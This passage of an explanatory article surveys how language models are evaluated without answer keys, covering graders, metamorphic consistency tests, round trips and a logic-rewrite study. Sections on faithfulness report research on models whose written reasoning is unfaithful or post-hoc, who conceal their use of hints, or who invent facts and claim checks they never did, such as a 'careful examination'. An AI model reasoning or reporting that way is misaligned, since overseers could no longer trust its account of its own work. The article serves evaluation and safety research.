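Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared the answer with the key would have scored 88.8%, so a high score on this kind of test doesn't show that a grader can check an argument. Even a full reference solution may not be enough. *LLMs cannot spot math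 errors* (2025) found that models given one still struggled to locate a student's first mistake. A corrected version of the student's own solution helped much more.

A wrong key misleads graders. The researchers next told seven of the graders that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had earlier found the exact first error without a key, it now passed the solution. When the false key contradicted sound solutions, the graders flagged far more of them, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the argument.

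In the experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier, judges often ignored a false key and relied on what they had learned in training. The physics graders probably deferred to a false key because they had no confident answer of their own. This could easily happen outside an experiment, since Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 HLE questions they reviewed closely.

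### The same reply to opposite questions

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful argument can still be valid, in which case it establishes its conclusion however the model got there. But an unfaithful argument is a poor guide to how the model will handle the next question, because the model may not use that argument there.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning by asking models whether X exceeds Y and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts, for instance by reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the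 salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" in 126 of 200 attempts, once on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

A step grader who saw only the first question would pass the answer and the argument. But if the model had really relied on hemispheres, it would have answered "Yes" to the second question. The pair is therefore a consistency test, in which the first question is the source case, the second is the follow-up case, and the metamorphic relation is that swapping the two places must reverse the answer. If the places differ in latitude, two "No" answers contradict each other, and an evaluator can see this without knowing where either place is.

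Arcuschin and colleagues had the correct answers and used them to set a stricter standard than contradiction. They put 4,834 pairs of questions to each model and collected ten responses per question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that type. Among these models, all now old, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The lowest figure makes Claude look somewhat better than it should, because the model gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions.

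A contradiction doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason faithfully from those facts. This could explain roughly half of the flagged pairs, in which the model changed its facts but not its line of argument. In about 18% of the flagged pairs, however, the model used the same facts and argued differently, which recall cannot explain. Consistent answers don't prove faithfulness either, since a model could give them for reasons it never writes down.

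### Answers fixed before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it starts to write, its reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting the reasoning short and prompting the model for its answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably had not needed the remaining steps.

Researchers now also train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. On three of the four tasks, including spotting anachronisms, the probes nearly always scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

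The researchers then altered the activations to push the models towards the opposite answer. The models often switched, and some invented facts to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a similar intervention to change models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. It reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal.

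These results are weaker evidence of an early decision than they appear. Cox and colleagues kept up the push while the model was writing, so it may have changed the reasoning as well as any decision made beforehand. Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The probe had picked up the word the model was about to write. For another model on MMLU questions, however, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. A successful probe therefore doesn't show by itself that the final answer is already settled.

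### When the written steps matter

Some tasks seem to require written reasoning. The fourth task in Cox and colleagues' study was logical deduction. The probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on it, and writing out the steps raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so that model apparently worked out many of the answers as it wrote.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. Stopping the models once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

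Difficulty also affects what a model can conceal. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini models could use a simple hint without mentioning it, but had to write out their working when using the hint took enough computation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe confirmed this in eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). With other kinds of hint, they found that the relationship between difficulty and concealment varied with the task and the model.

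Reasoning that omits a hint can still affect the answer, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. One can test this by replacing the reasoning with dots and seeing whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Reasoning can be necessary without being complete, as when it omits a hint that affected the answer.

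Written reasoning can also be necessary without meaning what it appears to mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. He also considers some earlier critical results obsolete because they came from older models.

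A grader can use the written reasoning without settling this dispute, as long as it gives bad reasoning more weight than good reasoning. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was right, but a reader can see that the solution contains no such examination. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

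### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

A grader can also check, without an answer key, whether the reasoning supports the answer that follows it. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, removed the final answer from about 65,000 multiple-choice responses and had a language model decide which option the remaining text supported. Its decision differed from the removed answer, or was inconclusive, in 0.9% to 13.3% of cases, depending on the model and language. English had some of the lowest rates and Korean the highest.

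These mismatches are a useful warning sign of a wrong answer. For one model answering in English, they appeared in 3.0% of all answers but 12.9% of wrong ones. The absolute rates are rough because the evaluator chose the same option as human annotators in only 15 of 24 test cases. Errors in translating the responses into English may also explain some of the difference between languages.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) applied the idea to AI safety tests, many of which have no correct answer to compare with. The share of responses whose reasoning did not fit the answer ranged from zero to 26%. The highest figure was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which provides only a summary of its reasoning, so the summary may sometimes have omitted the link between the reasoning and the answer. In a validation test, the scanner correctly classified none of five examples in which the reasoning contradicted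 itself.

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose combining several checks. Their score uses four numbers between 0 and 1: the validity of the steps (P), the support they give the answer (S), the agreement among repeated answers (C), and the similarity of the reasoning behind those answers (D). With equal weights, it is

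score = 100 × (P × S × C × D)^(1/4).

If three of the numbers are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.1, the score is 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. A serious failure on one check therefore still shows in the score when the others go well. The paper specifies a plan for testing the score on GSM8K and MATH but does not yet establish how well the score works.

In the pen problem, a model that adds instead of multiplying still gives reasoning that supports its answer, and it may give the same reasoning and answer every time. Only P could expose the mistake, and P usually depends on another model's judgement of the steps. If the evaluator knows that three packs must cost one and a half times as much as two, asking about nine pens would expose the mistake without a judgement of the steps.

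### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker replaces the grader's judgement with fixed rules. Someone writes the problem as a formal statement in a language such as Lean, and the model must supply a proof. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results, so a right answer alone is not enough. It doesn't matter whether the model chose its conclusion before finding the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system for mathematical research, relies on Lean in this way.

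The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person or another model must confirm that the statement matches the original question. Suppose someone needs seven pens, sold only in packs of three at £2 a pack, and a model writes the cost as (7 / 3) × 2 = 4. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7 / 3 is 2 and the checker accepts the proof. But two packs contain only six pens, so the buyer needs three packs, which cost £6. The proof is valid, but the answer is wrong because the model mistranslated the question into Lean. Many other questions, such as whether a patient's symptoms justify a scan, have no agreed formal statement.

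## How can a model be tested without an answer key?

Many questions people ask language models have neither a formal statement nor a reference answer. Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models, and one solution was to compare a program's outputs with one another.

### The oracle problem

Software testers use the word "oracle" for any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. Comparing the output with a stored reference answer is a simple example. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input.

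Suppose a route planner reports that the shortest route between two towns is 34 km long. A tester can easily confirm that the roads exist and that their lengths add up to 34 km. But the tester would have to solve the problem again with another method to confirm that no shorter route exists.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must also be 34 km long. If the program reports a different length, at least one of its two answers is wrong. The test works because a program that miscalculates part of a route will probably make a different error when it starts from the other end.

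They were particularly interested in tests that a program had already passed. Testers usually set these aside, but a correct output can conceal a bug. In one of their examples, a program searches a sorted list for a number by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the number. The faulty version discards one entry too many whenever it moves to the right. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it checks 15, skips 18, and correctly finds 25 in position 6. Searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither number is in the list, which exposes the bug.

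Testers of numerical programs had already checked whether outputs satisfied known equations, according to *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016). Chen and colleagues extended this to relations of any kind, including inequalities.

### What is a metamorphic relation?

*GenMorph* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 5 can run the program on 5 and −5. The results should be equal because x² = (−x)², so if they differ, the program has a fault.

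A metamorphic relation has a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define it in terms of the correct outputs, whether or not anybody knows them. Let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their correct outputs. The relation is valid if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

For the square function, P is x₂ = −x₁ and Q is y₂ = y₁. To test a model f, an evaluator chooses inputs that satisfy P, collects the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and checks whether they satisfy Q. Correct outputs always satisfy Q, so if these don't, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't identify which.

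Outputs that satisfy Q may still be wrong. For example, a program that returns |x| instead of x² gives equal results for 5 and −5. How many faults a relation can catch depends partly on how precise Q is. Ayerdi and colleagues describe a faulty program for computing powers that gives 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷. A rule that the two results must differ would miss this fault, and it isn't valid for every base, since 1⁸ = 1⁷. A better rule is that lowering the exponent by one must divide the result by the base. This rule catches the fault because half of 2 is 1, not 8.

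A reference answer covers only one question, but a metamorphic relation applies to every set of inputs that satisfies its input condition P. Once someone has a valid relation and a way to generate follow-up cases, a computer can run thousands of tests without reference answers. Finding a valid relation still requires knowledge of the subject.

### Kinds of relation for language

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Most require the answer to stay the same when the input changes, but language and logic allow several other kinds.

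| Kind | Example inputs | What correct outputs must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Both name the same city |
| Required change (negation) | True or false: "91 is a prime number" and "91 is not a prime number" | One is true and the other false |
| Monotonicity | "How many countries have a coast?" and "How many African countries have a coast?" | The number for Africa is no larger |
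| Symmetry | "How far is Oslo from Rome?" and "How far is Rome from Oslo?" | Both give the same distance |
| Transitivity | "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", "Is the Danube longer than the Thames?" and "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" | If the Nile beats the Danube and the Danube beats the Thames, the Nile beats the Thames |
| Combination of statements | True or false: "Oslo is in Norway", "Turin is in Spain" and "Oslo is in Norway and Turin is in Spain" | The combined statement is true only if both parts are true |
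| Translation there and back | An English paragraph to put into French, then the French version to put back into English | The final text means the same as the original |

The required relation depends on what the model outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". If the model labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative, the label must stay the same. If it predicts a star rating, the rating may rise but should not fall.

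The effect of swapping two names also depends on the question. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" must get the same answer after the swap, whereas the earlier question about the river and the salt flat must get the opposite one. The answer to "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" doesn't determine whether Ethan is hurting Sean, so a test that required the two answers to match, or to differ, would be invalid.

Transitivity and combination usually involve three answers. If a model says that the Nile is longer than the Danube and the Danube is longer than the Thames, but denies that the Nile is longer than the Thames, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The rule for combinations also applies in reverse. If a combined statement is false, at least one of its parts is false, so a model that rejects the combination but accepts every part contradicts itself.

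In an example from Cho and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 was tested on whether one sentence followed from another. It first answered "neutral", meaning the sentence neither followed from the other nor conflicted with it. After a paraphrase, it answered that the sentence did follow. The first answer was correct, because the text described a man playing music but did not establish that he was performing.

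### Early tests of language systems

Researchers were testing language systems in this way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that borrowed two types of test from metamorphic testing. An invariance test might replace the city in a tweet about an airline and require the model to judge the tweet's sentiment the same way. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame.", which must not make the judgement more positive. Neither test needs labelled tweets.

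Ribeiro and colleagues found that Google's commercial sentiment service, as it stood in 2019, failed 20.8% of the tests that replaced one location with another. In 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, its rating became more positive by over 0.1. They also tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. One, based on Google's BERT, was 91.1% accurate, but it changed its verdict in 4.4% of the tests that swapped the order of the two questions. It broke transitivity in 9.7% of another set of tests, for example by judging that question A duplicated both B and C but that B and C were not duplicates.

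*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied invariance to facts by testing whether models gave the same answer when a sentence was reworded. Models had to complete sentences like "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …". The test used 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. Consistency was measured only on the 31 relations that allow one correct answer per subject. Sharing a border was excluded because Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names a different neighbour each time has not contradicted itself.

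BERT-large gave the same answer to 61.1% of the pairs of wordings. Its accuracy was 48.1% with one standard wording per relation, but it was correct on every wording for only 29.5% of the facts. This is a strict measure, because each relation had between eight and nine wordings on average. Even so, the model evidently could not reliably retrieve many of the facts it had answered correctly in the standard wording. For comparison, the researchers included a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation. It was perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate.

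These systems are obsolete, and their failure rates don't describe current models, but the methods have spread. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models and found that publications increased rapidly after 2024.

### Round trips

Many tasks produce a long text with no single correct form. In a round-trip test, the model carries out an instruction and then undoes the change, and the evaluator compares the result with the original. The original serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write one for the test.

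In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models translate English paragraphs into another language and back, three times in a row. A separate program measured how close the final version was in meaning to the original. For code, the model might have to replace multiplication with repeated addition and then restore the multiplication. The researchers ran the original and final programs on the same 20 inputs and compared the outputs, so they didn't need to know the correct ones.

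Hong and colleagues tested whether round trips measure translation quality by comparing round-trip scores with the rankings from WMT 2024, a translation competition. The correlation exceeded 0.7 for four of the five language pairs. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they list only six models in the comparison, and with so few, a correlation of 0.7 could easily arise by chance on any one language pair.

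In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used longer chains of round trips to simulate office work in 52 professional fields. In one task, a model had to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. The model received each instruction in a new session. After ten round trips, the average similarity between the original and final documents was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4.

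About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least ten points in a single round trip. A short test would have missed a large difference between two models. After one round trip, GPT-5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%, but after ten, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi scored 64.1%.

The comparison takes work because it must distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg makes no difference, but changing it to 800 g ruins the dish. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of the 52 fields. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores.

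A model can easily pass a round-trip test by ignoring the first instruction and returning the document unchanged, because there is then nothing to undo. Laban and colleagues checked that the models had attempted the edits. They also excluded tasks that only add material to the original, since a model can reverse these by deleting the addition.

Errors can also cancel out. A model that converts dollars to euros at the wrong rate, then back at the same rate, will restore the accounts perfectly. A failed round trip doesn't show whether the outward or the return step went wrong. The method also doesn't suit tasks that discard information, such as summarizing, because nobody could reconstruct the original from the result.

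### What does a violation prove?

Suppose an evaluator asks each question in two wordings that have the same single correct answer. If the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the number of differing pairs puts a lower limit on the model's error rate.

Let N be the number of pairs and V the number in which the answers differ, so that the violation rate is v = V/N. The model has given 2N answers in total. Each of the V differing pairs contains at least one wrong answer, and no answer belongs to two pairs, so at least V of the 2N answers are wrong. Therefore

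average error rate ≥ V / 2N = v / 2.

If a model answers 1,000 pairs of questions and 200 pairs violate the expected relation, at least 200 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its average accuracy is at most 90%. The evaluator can establish this without knowing any of the correct answers. The same proof works for every valid relation between two inputs, including those that require the answers to differ.

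The true error rate may be much higher. BERT-large gave different answers to 38.9% of Elazar and colleagues' pairs, which implies an average error rate of at least 19%. On the standard wordings it was in fact wrong 51.9% of the time. For yes-or-no questions, one can identify the missing part exactly. When two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ, precisely one is wrong, so

average error rate = v / 2 + c,

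where c is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. These are consistent errors, and comparing the two answers cannot detect them.

The limit applies to the average accuracy over both wordings. In the example with 1,000 pairs, all 200 wrong answers might be to the reworded questions, in which case the model would score 100% on the originals and 80% on the rewordings. An evaluator who also has a key for the originals can calculate a minimum for the hidden defect rate, which is the share of pairs where the original answer is correct and the answer to the rewording is wrong. If the model's accuracy on the originals is 95%, it got 50 wrong, so at most 50 of the 200 violations involve a wrong original answer. The other 150 or more are hidden defects, a rate of at least 15%. In general, the rate is at least v − (1 − A), where v is the violation rate and A is the accuracy on the originals.

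More versions of a question can give a stronger result. If m versions have the same correct answer and the largest group of matching answers has g members, at most g answers can be correct, because correct answers must match. At least m − g are therefore wrong. If five versions produce the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, at least two are wrong, an error rate of at least 40%. The most common answer may also be wrong. If the correct answer is 15, four of the five are wrong. Comparing these answers only in pairs would show an error rate of at least 35%, which is half the share of pairs that differ (seven of ten).

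### When does the proof hold?

The proof holds only if the versions share a single correct answer. If a rewording changes the meaning, or the question has several acceptable answers, two different replies may both be right. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. At that rate, 120 of the 200 violations above would be genuine, and the lower limit would fall from 10% to 6%.

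The evaluator must also recognise equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5, or the test will count violations that did not occur. The evaluator must then decide whether "I don't know" counts as wrong, because this determines whether a model that answers one version and declines the other has made an error.

A model that gives two different answers has made an error, even if the difference is due to chance and not to the rewording. Randomness does affect the explanation of the error, however. To estimate how much of the violation rate is due to the new wording, the evaluator can ask the original question twice and measure how often those answers differ. Such variation was not a major problem in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

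Finally, the calculation covers only the questions in the test. If an evaluator searches for questions on which the model contradicts itself, the violation rate will be higher than in ordinary use. Each contradiction is still real, but the rate no longer estimates how often users would encounter one.

### What can two accuracy scores not show?

Evaluators often measure accuracy on a set of questions, reword them, and measure accuracy again. A model that scores 80% both times may still have been affected by the rewording, because it could have answered different questions correctly each time.

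Let A be the accuracy on the originals, B the accuracy on the rewordings, and J the share of questions that the model answers correctly in both forms. J can't exceed A or B, because every question counted in J also counts towards both of them. For the lower limit, consider the questions that the model gets wrong at least once. It gets a share 1 − A wrong in the original form and a share 1 − B wrong in the reworded form. Even if no question is in both groups, their combined share is (1 − A) + (1 − B), which leaves at least A + B − 1 answered correctly both times. Since J can't be negative,

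max(0, A + B − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, B).

When both scores are 80%, J can therefore be anything from 60% to 80%. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 20 wrong in each form. If these are the same 20 questions, it answers the other 80 correctly both times. If they are 20 different questions each time, it answers only 60 correctly in both forms. In that case, the rewording changes the result on 40 questions, but the average stays the same because the 20 losses and 20 gains cancel out.

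J is the consistent accuracy, and the way to measure it is to record the result for each question and match the two versions. If only the two averages are available, the violation rate can narrow the range. Whenever exactly one of the two answers is correct, the answers must differ, so the share of such pairs is at most v. Adding A and B counts each doubly correct pair twice and each pair with one correct answer once. It follows that

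J ≥ (A + B − v) / 2.

Measuring both accuracy and consistency can reveal more than measuring either alone. If both scores are 80% and the violation rate is 20%, consistent accuracy is at least 70%, and exactly 70% for yes-or-no questions. If the violation rate is unknown, we can conclude only that consistent accuracy is at least 60%.

### Why memorised answers help less

A follow-up question makes it harder for a model to rely on an answer memorised in training, especially if the follow-up has a different correct answer. If a model has memorised that six pens cost £4 and repeats £4 when asked about nine pens, it breaks the expected relation between the two answers.

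A light paraphrase gives less protection against memorisation, because the model may still reproduce a memorised answer that is both consistent and correct. To rule this out, an evaluator can also write new source questions, which takes less work for a consistency test because the questions need no reference answers.

Hong and colleagues followed this approach by having Qwen2.5-72B generate new paragraphs and programming problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B got the highest code score, 85.1%, but it may have benefited from problems written by a model of its own family. Laban and colleagues instead used real documents from the internet. A model that had memorised one of these documents during training might damage it in one step and restore it from memory in a later one, which would inflate its score.

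## What do logically equivalent rewrites reveal?

Formal logic has rules for rewriting a statement that provably preserve its meaning, while ordinary rewording in English may change it. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues used such rules to test six language models, a method they called logic-grounded metamorphic testing (LGMT). The models changed their answers on 21% to 29% of the rewritten questions, although the correct answers should have stayed the same. The test itself caused some of these changes, and the rest have several possible explanations.

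### From English to logic and back

Each question consists of premises and a conclusion. The model should answer True if the premises guarantee the conclusion, False if they guarantee its opposite, and Unknown if they do neither. It has to take the premises as given, so if the premises are that all fish can fly and that Hugo is a fish, the correct answer for the conclusion that Hugo can fly is True.

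In one of the researchers' examples, the premises are that all social media applications have chat or video features and that TikTok is a social media application. The conclusion that TikTok has chat or video features is True.

An evaluator could reword these sentences directly, but that risks semantic drift, an unintended change of meaning. For example, the premise "My car has four wheels" implies the conclusion "I own a car". Replacing "car" with "vehicle" in the premise removes this implication, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. A model that then changes its answer from True to Unknown is correct.

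Zhou and colleagues therefore make their changes in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "or", "not" and "if". Their datasets already contain a formula for each sentence. The formula for the first TikTok premise is

∀x (S(x) → (C(x) ∨ V(x))).

The formula means that for every x, if x is a social media application (S), then x has chat features (C) or video features (V). A rule turns the formula into an equivalent one. A language model then translates the result back into English, with instructions not to reason about or simplify it.

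The rewrites are of four kinds. A formula rewrite changes the structure of a statement. For example, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", because each is false only when A is true and B is false. The first premise becomes

∀x (¬S(x) ∨ C(x) ∨ V(x)),

or in English, every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features.

A symbol rewrite replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones. In the rewritten problem, all objects with property P have property Q or R, and object a has property P. The model must judge whether a has Q or R.

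A premise rewrite changes the list of premises without changing the individual statements. It can reverse the order, repeat the premise about TikTok, add an irrelevant premise, or join two premises with "and".

A conclusion rewrite adds something that should not change the answer. For example, the model might have to judge whether TikTok has chat or video features "or five times five equals one". Other versions add a true clause with "and", or a double negation.

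### How the experiment worked

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from three collections of logic problems: FOLIO (995 questions, written by human experts), LogicNLI (4,245) and ProverQA (1,000). Of their 20 metamorphic relations, one suited none of the questions. Applying the other 19 produced 76,298 pairs of original and rewritten questions. That was too many to run on every model, so they sampled up to 200 pairs per relation, 3,091 in all.

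The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek Chat and two models optimised for complex reasoning, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. The researchers tried four prompt styles, with and without worked examples, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Their main results come from prompts with the instruction but no examples.

The datasets also contain reference answers, which make it possible to sort the pairs by correctness as well as consistency. GPT-5.2's 3,091 pairs fall into four groups:

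- It was right both times on 56.84% (1,757 pairs). This is its consistent accuracy.
- It was right on the original and then changed its answer on 16.50% (510 pairs). This is its hidden defect rate.
- It gave the same wrong answer twice on 16.40% (507 pairs). These are consistent errors.
- It was wrong on the original and then gave a different answer on 10.26% (317 pairs).

The second and fourth groups add up to the violation rate, 26.76%, and the first and second add up to the accuracy on the original questions, 73.34%. Of the correct original answers, 22.5% (16.50 / 73.34) changed after a rewrite.

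The groups also show roughly how accurate GPT-5.2 was on the rewrites. It was right in the first group and wrong in the second and third. In the fourth, its new answer may have been correct or wrong, since there are three labels. Its accuracy was therefore between 56.84% and 67.10%. The higher figure is six points below its accuracy on the originals.

This drop matters because random variation would make a model gain about as many correct answers as it lost. For GPT-5.2, losses must have exceeded gains by at least six points, so the rewrites made the questions harder or introduced mistakes into some of them. By the same calculation, the minimum drop is 2.0 to 4.3 points for four of the other models. For Llama it is only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

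| Model | Right both times | Right, then changed | Same wrong answer twice | Wrong, then a different answer | Share of correct original answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.97% | 12.56% | 18.19% | 8.28% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.84% | 16.50% | 16.40% | 10.26% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.71% | 15.72% | 13.85% | 13.72% | 21.7% |
| o4-mini | 56.20% | 13.17% | 21.74% | 8.89% | 19.0% |
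| DeepSeek Chat | 55.65% | 14.27% | 19.64% | 10.45% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.38% | 13.01% | 22.19% | 12.42% | 19.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate on the originals (73.53% and 73.34%), but Claude answered both the original and the rewrite correctly on four more pairs in every hundred. The violation rate alone is a poor way to rank the models. DeepSeek Reasoner has the highest rate, at 29.44%, yet ranks third on consistent accuracy. Llama has a lower violation rate than GPT-5.2, partly because it repeated more of its mistakes.

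### Which rewrites changed the answers?

Conclusion rewrites changed 33.8% of answers on average and symbol rewrites 33.1%, compared with 24.8% for formula rewrites and 16.3% for premise rewrites. All six models changed their answers least often after premise rewrites and most often after symbol or conclusion rewrites. The overall violation rate therefore depends on the proportion of each rewrite type in the sample. Premise rewrites made up about a third, and a smaller share would have raised the overall rate.

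The models differed more on particular rewrites. Adding a false clause with "or" changed 53% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers but only 23.5% of o4-mini's. GPT-5.2's answers changed most often when a true clause was added with "and" (44%), and Llama's changed most often with double negation (47.5%).

### What did better prompts change?

Asking DeepSeek Reasoner for step-by-step reasoning made it more accurate but less consistent. Its accuracy on the originals rose from 61.76% to 72.44% and its consistent accuracy from 49.89% to 56.71%, while its violation rate rose from 20.67% to 29.44%. The share of pairs on which it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.44% to 13.85%, so its earlier consistency came partly from repeating mistakes.

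Every model had its best accuracy on the originals when the prompt combined the instruction with worked examples, and all but DeepSeek Chat also had their best consistent accuracy. GPT-5.2's violation rate fell to 18.57%, while DeepSeek Chat's rose slightly, to 25.98%. Even with these prompts, 13% to 19% of each model's correct original answers changed after a rewrite. The examples may have helped partly by showing when to answer Unknown. If so, some of the earlier errors came from misunderstanding the task.

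### How many violations were false alarms?

To estimate how many of the reported violations were false, Zhou and colleagues drew 360 at random from the 4,613 that the six models produced. GPT-5.4 compared the English of each rewrite with the formula it was meant to express, and flagged 54 as doubtful. People then checked those 54 and found four mistranslations. In another case, a program had misread a model's answer. The researchers therefore put the false-report rate at 5 in 360, or 1.4%.

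That figure may be too low, because people did not check the 306 cases that GPT-5.4 had passed. If 5% of those were also mistranslations, they would add about 15 false alarms and raise the rate to 5.6%.

A more serious problem is that the audit began with the rewritten formula. If the dataset's original formula misrepresents the original English, the rewrite is a different question even when every later step is correct. It would still pass the audit, because the new English matches the new formula.

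This happened in the study's own example of a symbol rewrite. The original premises say that a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms" and rule out every type of training except supervised learning, so the conclusion that it uses supervised learning is True. But the formula for the quoted premise means only that *if* the model is trained with something, it is a machine learning algorithm. This would hold even if the model were trained with nothing. The other premises have the same if-then form, so the rewritten premises don't establish that a training algorithm exists, which the conclusion requires.

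The tested model correctly answered Unknown, on the grounds that the premises do not guarantee that such a thing exists. Zhou and colleagues count this answer as a failure and attribute it to the loss of meaningful names.

Traditional logic takes "all A are B" to imply that at least one A exists, but modern logic does not. In the tests in *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), GPT-5 always followed the modern reading, while several other models mixed the two. A model that applies modern logic strictly is more likely to change its answer when a formula drops an existence claim, so false alarms of this kind may count against the models that are best at logic.

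### Errors in the datasets

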